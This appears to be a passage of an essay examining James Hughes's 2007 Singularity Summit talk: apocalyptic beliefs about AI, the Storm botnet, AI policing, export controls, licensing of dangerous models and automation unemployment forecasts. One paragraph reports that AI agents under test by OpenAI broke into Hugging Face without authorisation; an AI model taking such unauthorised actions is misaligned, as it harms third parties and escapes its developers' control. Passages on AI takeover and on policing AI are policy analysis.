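A belief can resemble a religious one and still be true. Hughes accepted this objection, and wrote that he wasn't trying to assess the evidence for exponential change or catastrophic risk. People can also extrapolate badly without religious influence. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, recall that in 1904 the historian Henry Adams derived a "Law of Acceleration" from the growth of coal extraction. He later predicted that progress would resemble a straight line to infinity by 2025 or earlier. A critic of Adams should ask whether coal extraction is evidence about thought.

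Singularitarians also list differences between the Singularity and the Rapture, the moment when Christ is supposed to carry off the faithful. One list, which Hughes found on Wikipedia and presumed a Singularitarian had written, includes the lack of religious trappings and of revenge on unbelievers, which hardly matter for his argument. It also includes two differences that do matter, because a person who believes both is neither a utopian nor a fatalist: the Singularity's outcome is uncertain, and it depends on what humans do.

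Not every Singularitarian thinks the Singularity is inevitable. Fisher and Severini distinguish people who think that technology will inevitably transform humanity from those who think it merely likely. Kurzweil belongs to the first group and has called the Singularity our "destiny". Bostrom belongs to the second. He argued that the transformation depends on present trends continuing and on superintelligence being feasible, and that neither is guaranteed. Hughes's charge of fatalism therefore applies quite well to Kurzweil but poorly to Bostrom.

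The charge of assuming a good outcome is weakest against the Singularity Institute, though the institute may have overrated its own importance. It began in 2000 with the aim of speeding up AI, but Yudkowsky soon began to worry about the consequences. By 2009, according to a description by Ronald Bailey reproduced in the blog post *Singularity Summit Postscript* (2009), the institute existed because of the fear that AIs might come to regard us as annoying organic matter, better used as computronium. Anna Salamon, a fellow of the institute, told that year's Summit that controlling an intelligence explosion after it started would be like putting a leash on an exploding atomic bomb. Bailey also quotes her as calling Friendly AI the "hardest goal humans have ever tried".

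In the next chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic's book, Yudkowsky gave a rival account of the biases involved. He argued that people may tend to underestimate the risk of extinction because they judge danger by the examples they can remember, and humanity has never gone extinct. He compared them to people on flood plains, who prepare only for floods as bad as the worst they have experienced.

But another of his examples should worry anyone with a vivid story about the future. Researchers asked one group of professional forecasters how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to break off diplomatic relations in 1983. They asked a second group about a Russian invasion of Poland followed by such a break. The second group gave a significantly higher probability, although the longer story can't be more likely than the shorter one. Detailed accounts of how an AI escapes and takes over are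 misleadingly persuasive in the same way.

So psychology gives reasons to suspect both alarm and calm. Fisher and Severini report that Geoffrey Hinton, one of the most prominent AI researchers to warn of extinction, has attributed the difference between optimists and pessimists to mood and described himself as "mildly depressed". His mood is a fair reason to check his arguments rather than skip them.

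### What people who expect the end want to do about it

Hughes relied mostly on historical examples to show that beliefs about the end of the world affect what people do. Billet, White and colleagues (2026), in *End of world beliefs are common, diverse, and predict how people perceive*, tested this with surveys. They ran six pilot studies with 2,079 people in total, then a main study of 1,409 American adults whose design they registered in advance. The sample included Catholics, mainline and evangelical Protestants, Jews, Muslims and people with no religion.

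Petrova (2026), in *Apocalyptic views are surprisingly common among Americans and predict responses to existential hazards*, used a questionnaire to measure people's beliefs about the end of the world: how near it is, whether humans will cause it, whether a god or other supernatural force will, how much personal control they have over it, and whether it will be good or bad. The researchers then randomly assigned each participant to read about one kind of global risk: economic, environmental, geopolitical, societal or technological. Participants rated how severe the risk was, how much of it they could tolerate, and whether they would support extreme action, such as devoting a huge share of the national budget to the problem or imposing martial law.

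Nearly a third of participants thought the world would end in their lifetime. Those who thought the end was near saw the risks as more severe and were more willing to support extreme action, while those who expected a divine cause were less willing to support it. These patterns held after the researchers controlled for political conservatism, religious fundamentalism, conspiratorial thinking and neuroticism.

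The result about divine causes supports what Hughes wrote about fatalism. The result about nearness fits less well with the test he gave in 2007, because the people most convinced that the end is close are also keen to act. It also seems to conflict with the psychologist Steven Pinker's claim that constant talk of doom would make people give up. According to *A Detailed Critique of One Section of Steven Pinker's Chapter "Existential Threats"*, Pinker cited a 2013 survey in four English-speaking countries. Among people who thought our way of life would probably end within a century, most agreed that they had to focus on looking after themselves and those they loved. The two findings may be compatible, since someone can store food for their family and also vote for a carbon tax.

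People who thought the end would be a good thing tolerated more risk, as Hughes would have expected of utopians, but they also gave more support to extreme action. Petrova reports that the researchers found this puzzling. Hughes's remark about millennialists and authoritarian methods suggests one explanation, that people who expect a perfect world will put up with martial law on the way to it. The survey can't confirm this guess or show that the beliefs cause the attitudes. It also sampled the general public, not people who work on AI.

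### A forecast of doom with a treaty attached

Yudkowsky's position has changed a great deal since 2007. His 2025 book with Nate Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, forecasts that superintelligence made with anything like present methods would kill everyone. The institute has largely turned from designing safe AI to campaigning for governments to stop the race to build superintelligence. In November 2025 its researchers published a draft international agreement under which a coalition led by the United States and China would limit the training of large AI systems.

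Critics still compare Singularity thinking to religion. An essay on a Social Science Research Council site discusses today's "AI doomers" alongside a Wikipedia list of more than 200 predicted dates for the apocalypse. The list is a good reason to distrust people who name dates, but it is weaker evidence that the world is safe, because nobody would be around to add a correct prediction of human extinction to it.

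Hughes's other complaint, about the neglect of politics, no longer applies to Yudkowsky, but it still applies to some other writers on AI. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) criticises two recent accounts of humans gradually losing control to AI because they show society moving towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. He expects people to organise and fight back, perhaps well before the technology arrives.

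Yudkowsky and Soares forecast doom with near certainty, but they also campaign for a treaty. They therefore pass Hughes's atomic war test on action, since he asked for international agreements. Whether they pass on certainty depends on what they are certain of. The man in Hughes's example is sure that the war will happen, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares are sure of what will follow if somebody builds the machine, and they want governments to prevent anyone from building it. This is closer to being sure that a nuclear war would kill millions, which is not a sign of millennialist bias.

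Cannon (2008), a Mormon transhumanist who admired Hughes's chapter, made a similar distinction in *James Hughes on Apocalypticism and Millennialism*, writing that scripture gives precedent for treating prophecies of disaster as warnings meant to make people work to prevent the disasters. Yudkowsky and Soares may still be far too confident about what would happen, but a critic has to answer their arguments about machines to show that.

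In 2023 Yudkowsky wrote in *Time* that governments enforcing an international ban should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. This sounds like the readiness for violence that Hughes had warned about in people who believe everything is at stake, though arms control has also sometimes rested on threats of that kind. The messianic streak is easier to see in Yudkowsky's hope that a few enhanced geniuses will design a safe superintelligence once a treaty is in place.

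## Hughes's proposals for public control: detection, treaties, licences and a social wage

Hughes wanted regulation partly to protect AI from its opponents. When Hibbard complained in May 2006 that nobody at the first Summit would speak for regulation, Hughes replied by email the same day that he expected calls for a complete ban. He thought that if supporters of AI proposed "moderate regulations" first, they could reduce the risk of hostile or runaway AI and still benefit from the technology.

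The tactic works only if moderate rules prevent accidents that would make people demand a ban. Hughes knew that enforcement was a weak point. In the same email, he recommended inviting Gary Marchant, a law professor who had written about how poorly global rules on genetics and nanotechnology might work.

### A worm that hit back

Hughes wanted governments and security companies to watch the internet for self-willed machine intelligence, meaning software that pursues its own aims. The venture capitalist Steve Jurvetson had told the Summit about evolving AI on purpose, but Hughes worried that programs loose on the network might evolve without anyone intending it. He said they wouldn't have to be clever to cause trouble, since cockroaches, rats and feral dogs aren't clever but are "extremely annoying".

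His example was the Storm worm, which was in the news that week. It spread through emails that tricked people into opening an attachment or following a link. Each infected computer joined a botnet, a network of machines that criminals control remotely. Older botnets took orders from a central server, which the police could shut down. Storm's machines instead found their instructions through a peer-to-peer network like those people use to share files (Holz, Steiner and colleagues, 2008, *Measurements and Mitigation of Peer-to-Peer-based Botnets*). Every day the program calculated 32 search terms from the date, and the criminals could calculate the same terms in advance and leave instructions under them.

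Storm also retaliated against the scans that universities run to find infected machines when students return in the autumn. If a scanner touched a Storm machine, the rest of the botnet flooded the scanner with traffic, sometimes for more than a day, according to InformationWeek's *Storm Botnet Puts Up Defenses And Starts Attacking Back*. Hughes quoted a university security director who found this behaviour new and a little scary. He also quoted Gunter Ollmann of IBM, who had never seen such an automated response, but Hughes left out Ollmann's next remark, that the response had more to do with the structure of the botnet than with the worm. Most companies were in less danger than universities because they kept their scanners on private networks, where Storm couldn't find them.

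Storm reacted automatically, but it had no will of its own. Enright, Voelker and colleagues, in *Storm*, describe how its creators redesigned the network more than once to evade researchers. The criminals' servers repackaged the program every minute, which made it harder for security software to recognise. But evolution needs inherited differences that help some copies survive better than others, and people made Storm's improvements.

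Hughes's figure of up to two million machines was much closer to researchers' counts than Bailey's 50 million. Brandon Enright, an analyst at the University of California, San Diego, wrote software to crawl the botnet and found about 1.5 million infected PCs in July 2007, with about 200,000 reachable at any one time (McMillan, 2007, *Storm Worm Now Just a Squall*). The security company SecureWorks put the total at between 250,000 and one million (Vaas, 2007, *The Storm Worm Is Not Causing the Sky to Fall*). Estimates of up to 50 million were circulating in the press, so Bailey may have found his figure there rather than misheard Hughes's count of infected messages.

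Part of the disagreement comes from counting different things. Enright guessed that Storm had infected 15 million PCs since January, but their owners had cleaned most of them. Even careful counts are uncertain because machines change address and other people on the network interfere, among other difficulties listed in *The Heisenbot Uncertainty Problem* by Kanich, Levchenko and colleagues.

The botnet was already shrinking when Hughes spoke. Antivirus companies had become better at finding it since July. On 11 September, two days after the Summit, Microsoft added Storm to the removal tool that comes with Windows, and infections fell by another 20% overnight. By October, Enright counted 160,000 infected machines, only 20,000 of them reachable at once. This is good evidence for Hughes's proposal to build on existing defences against viruses. It also suggests that private companies can do much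 of the detection and removal without an international police force, at least for a program they have learned to recognise.

Brooks's comparison of accidental AI to an accidental 747, which Corwin reported, is a reasonable objection to the idea that a human-level mind could appear from nowhere. It is weaker against Hughes, whose argument required only cockroach-level intelligence, since natural selection produced cockroaches without a designer. But most random changes to a computer program break it, and Hughes had no example of software evolving in the wild. He had looked for security experts who were worried about future threats from AI and found very few.

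AI agents that OpenAI was testing are a better example of self-willed software. In July 2026 they broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, as the evaluator METR reported the following month. Nobody had authorised the break-in, but OpenAI had deliberately built the agents and was running them. A detection system therefore needs to watch developers' own computers as well as the public internet.

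Hughes thought that an international force policing AI would probably need AI too, perhaps tied by some sort of loyalty to human institutions. He saw this as a difficulty with his plan, because a weak AI would miss the threat, and the force's officers might not be able to control one powerful enough to detect it. He compared them to a soldier riding an elephant into battle. He hoped that enhanced humans would help.

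The puzzle is less severe for a threat like Storm, because a detector can be a narrow program that only recognises one kind of software. But if the software can disguise itself from narrow programs, the puzzle is as severe as before.

### From Wassenaar to the chip rules

Hughes was surprised that nobody at the Summit had mentioned the Wassenaar Arrangement. He described it as an agreement that 40 countries signed in 1996 to restrict trade in cryptographic software, expert systems and supercomputers. Its lists do cover encryption and high-performance computers, alongside conventional weapons, but it had 33 founding members and had grown to 40 by the time he spoke.

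Under Wassenaar, which is not a treaty, members agree on lists of sensitive goods, and each decides under its own laws what to export. The controls largely exempt software already in the public domain. They also apply to exports, so they do not stop a company from developing a dangerous program and running it in its own country. Wassenaar would have done almost nothing about the feral software Hughes had just described, but it did support his more modest point that officials already regulated some dangerous software and that futurists should be talking to them.

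The arrangement would be poorly suited to controlling AI today because its members decide by consensus, Russia is a member, and China is not. Governments now rely more on their own export controls. Since October 2022, the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China, though it has changed the rules repeatedly. Export controls suit chips better than software because nobody can copy a chip over the internet.

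The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, a treaty that opened for signature in 2024, requires governments to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law when they or others use AI. It leaves out national defence and doesn't limit how capable a system may become. The draft agreement that Yudkowsky's institute published in 2025 would limit training, but it is only a proposal.

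Hughes also wanted countries to cooperate on research. He said the Human Genome Project had set aside 5% of its funding to study the ethical, legal and social effects of genetics, and an American nanotechnology programme had done the same. A similar fund for AI could pay for conferences like the Summit, so that people could attend without buying a $50 ticket. Governments could agree to such cooperation much more easily than to inspections, but it would not restrain anyone.

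The obvious objection to treaties is that they are very hard to get. Hughes (2010), in *Problems of Transhumanism*, quoted Yudkowsky's view that it was much easier to raise a hundred million dollars for a project than to "push through a global political change". Hughes regarded this as contempt for democracy, but he admitted that faith in democracy was hard to sustain after serious climate negotiations had collapsed and international institutions had failed to stop the spread of weapons of mass destruction.

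Yudkowsky was probably right about the relative difficulty, but being easier to fund doesn't make a project likely to succeed. He now campaigns for the kind of global political change he had thought so difficult.

### Cars, bombs and a possible ban

Near the end of the talk, Hughes suggested regulating AI according to how much damage it could do. Anyone could presumably still use ordinary software freely. Perhaps people should need a licence for an advanced system that is as dangerous as a car, as they do to drive. Superintelligences above a certain level should perhaps belong only to governments, as nuclear weapons do.

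The talk and its abstract differ on who would hold the licence. In the talk, Hughes compared it to a driver's licence, which suggests that a human owner or user would apply. In the abstract, the applicants are "minds wishing to exercise capacities" as dangerous as weapons or cars, which could include an enhanced human or the AI itself. Licensing the AI is a much stranger idea, because an examiner would have to test the character of a machine that might know what the examiner wanted to hear. Even a licence for human users would need more than the equivalent of a driving test. Hughes said that a driving licence proves you are not a sociopath, but the test mostly checks driving ability.

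He then went further than the moderate regulation in his email, saying that some technology might have to be banned and that perhaps it was not always "better to be dead than to delay the Singularity". He did not say which technology, who would decide, or how long a delay might last.

Bailey objected that governments can be "not-so-smart superhuman psychopaths", responsible for most of the 262 million violent deaths he counted in the twentieth century. Hughes partly answers this in his abstract by reserving the most dangerous capacities for "accountable democratic governance". But several nuclear-armed governments are not democratic, and they would be unlikely to leave superintelligence to those that are. Even democracies find it hard to hold secret weapons programmes accountable.

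Bailey also doubted that anyone could permanently stop psychopathic individuals or groups from building AI in secret. He concluded that everyone should hope the Singularity Institute would build a friendly one first. This doesn't follow if a temporary ban could delay dangerous AI long enough to make the technology safer. The length of the delay depends on how easily inspectors can find secret projects. Nuclear inspectors can look for uranium and large industrial plants. The most capable AI systems now depend on huge data centres, which are much easier to find than the three programmers in shorts Hughes had joked about. But better methods could make smaller projects dangerous, and a finished model is a file that someone can steal and copy.

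A company already issues something like the licence Hughes proposed. In November 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which share the same underlying model. Fable is generally available and has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Organisations that work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply to use Mythos.

This resembles a driving licence in that applicants must show a legitimate reason for using a dangerous capability. But Anthropic writes the conditions, judges the applications and profits from the customers it approves, whereas a public authority that doesn't sell cars issues driving licences under rules made by a legislature. The arrangement also controls only who may use the model, while Hughes's top level would have regulated who may own it. Contrary to that proposal, private companies own the leading systems.

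Current laws match only part of what Hughes proposed. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to notify the European Commission, assess and reduce serious risks, and report serious incidents. It also bans some uses of AI, such as certain kinds of social scoring. A 2025 California law requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report critical incidents. Neither law requires developers to obtain a licence before training a model or reserves a level of capability for governments.

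In May 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, asked the US Senate for an agency to license the most capable AI systems. Critics replied that licences would mainly protect companies like his from new competitors. Hughes did not discuss this danger. It is serious because established companies know the most about the technology and would have great influence over the licensing test.

### Sixty per cent out of work

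Hughes also expected automation to destroy most jobs, because machines would do intellectual as well as physical labour. Economists had always said that markets create new jobs, but the only jobs Hughes could think of that people would do better than advanced robots were sex work, psychiatry and writing poetry. He said this was "not a real human economy".

Hughes cited a forecast of 50% unemployment by 2050 from Marshall Brain, the founder of the website HowStuffWorks. In *Robotic Nation*, Brain expected robots to hold over half of American jobs by about 2050, and his imaginary history of the future puts over half the workforce out of work in 2055. He went through the industries in the 2000 census and assumed robots would take nearly every job in construction, manufacturing, transport, hotels and restaurants, along with at least 15 million in wholesale and retail. That comes to about 50 million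 of 114 million jobs, or 44%, which is short of the half he forecast, though he called his total conservative. He also thought airlines might eliminate pilots as early as 2015.

Hughes also said that the National Academy of Sciences had published a paper two weeks earlier predicting 60% unemployment from automation by 2030. He was probably referring to a pilot study that the economist Stuart Elliott had presented at a National Academies workshop that summer. The institution, percentage and year match, but the study did not forecast unemployment.

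Elliott used a government database that rates the abilities each occupation needs on a seven-point scale, and grouped these abilities into language, reasoning, vision and movement. He then read recent AI research and assumed that its ideas would take a decade to develop and another to spread. On that basis he gave the computers of 2030 a score of 4 for language, 5 for reasoning, and 3 each for vision and movement. Top executives needed 5 for language and 4 for vision, so they were safe from replacement. Most schoolteachers needed no more than 4 for anything, so a computer could in principle replace them. Occupations that computers could in principle take over employed 60% of American workers, according to the National Academies' *Promising New Data and Research Methods*.

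Elliott told the workshop that "you are not supposed to believe any of this", since he was only trying out a method. Education Week's *Job Skills of the Future in Researchers' Crystal Ball* (2007) reported that he also said 60% of workers would not necessarily be unemployed, but would need unprecedented investment in education to stay ahead of computers. The claim became stronger as others repeated it. SSTI, an American organisation that promotes technology-based development, wrote that 60% of the workforce "will be displaced", and Hughes restated this as unemployment. However, he called the figure "way too optimistic", partly because he expected people to start destroying the robots.

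Hughes was closer to Elliott's longer-term view. Elliott speculated that some people would be unable to compete with computers even by working for nothing. He thought society might eventually have to help people find satisfaction and income outside paid work.

Kenneth Spenner, a sociologist who responded to Elliott at the workshop, illustrated the economists' reply with the example of telephone operators. He said that thirty years earlier, Elliott's method would have correctly predicted that digital switching would eliminate operators, but would have missed all the jobs in call centres and telemarketing that the same technology made possible. Spenner said he knew of no technology in the past 200 years that had only eliminated occupations and raised the skills that work required.

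Elliott also seems to have misjudged which jobs were most exposed. His method led him to project that computers could displace 88% of workers in food preparation and serving, but only 21% in computing and mathematics and 6% in law. Today's AI is much better at writing software and legal documents than at working in a restaurant kitchen.

American unemployment is nowhere near either forecast. It was 4.1% in October 2026, when employers added 165,000 jobs, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026). Scripps News' *US hiring unexpectedly stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) reports that it fell to 4% in November, even though employers cut 6,000 jobs when forecasters had expected them to add 90,000. Unemployment can fall when employers cut jobs because the job count comes from a separate survey, and because people who stop looking for work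 no longer count as unemployed. The rate also doesn't measure what the remaining jobs pay. Still, it would have to rise fifteenfold by 2030 to reach the figure Hughes quoted.

The National Academies' *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Work* (2025) describes the industrialised world as "awash in jobs". Its American figures date from about three years after the pandemic recession began, so they are poor evidence about the effects of the latest AI.

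The historical record so far supports the economists. Elliott (2018) points out in *Artificial Intelligence, Robots, and Work* that roughly 80% of workers were in agriculture two centuries ago, compared with a few per cent now, and he could easily imagine a similar shift over the next few decades. But the farm workers moved to jobs that tractors couldn't do. Brain argues in *Robotic Nation FAQ* that intelligent robots would compete for the new jobs too, including building and repairing robots. He adds that even if new work did appear, it might come too slowly for 50 million people who had lost their jobs within a decade or two.

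The dispute therefore depends on whether people will remain better than machines at enough kinds of valuable work. In *Beyond Job Displacement*, Autor and Thompson (2026) expect AI to change the value of human expertise rather than simply eliminate jobs. But they consider scenarios ranging from gradual automation to human labour becoming completely obsolete, and they think it is very difficult to know which occupations will thrive.

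Hughes proposed a social wage as the remedy but did not specify an amount or a tax to fund it. Brain proposed paying every American citizen $25,000 a year. For about 300 million people, that would have cost $7.5 trillion a year, in an economy that produced about $10 trillion. Brain planned to start at $500 each and raise the payment over one or two decades, trusting that the extra spending would make the economy grow. Spending alone could not have sustained that growth for long, because someone or something has to produce what people buy. A large social wage becomes affordable only if the robots arrive and are as productive as Brain expected.

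No country pays its people a living income from automation. Alaska has paid residents a yearly dividend from invested oil revenue since 1982. Hughes could have cited this as a precedent for a government sharing wealth that takes few workers to produce, though the payment is far too small to live on.

Brain argued that a guaranteed income would free people from employers, who can drive down wages when the alternative is destitution. It would also make people depend on whoever controls the payments. People whose labour nobody needs can't strike, so they would have to protect their income by voting. If machine minds could also vote, as Hughes's abstract proposes, humans might lose that protection too.
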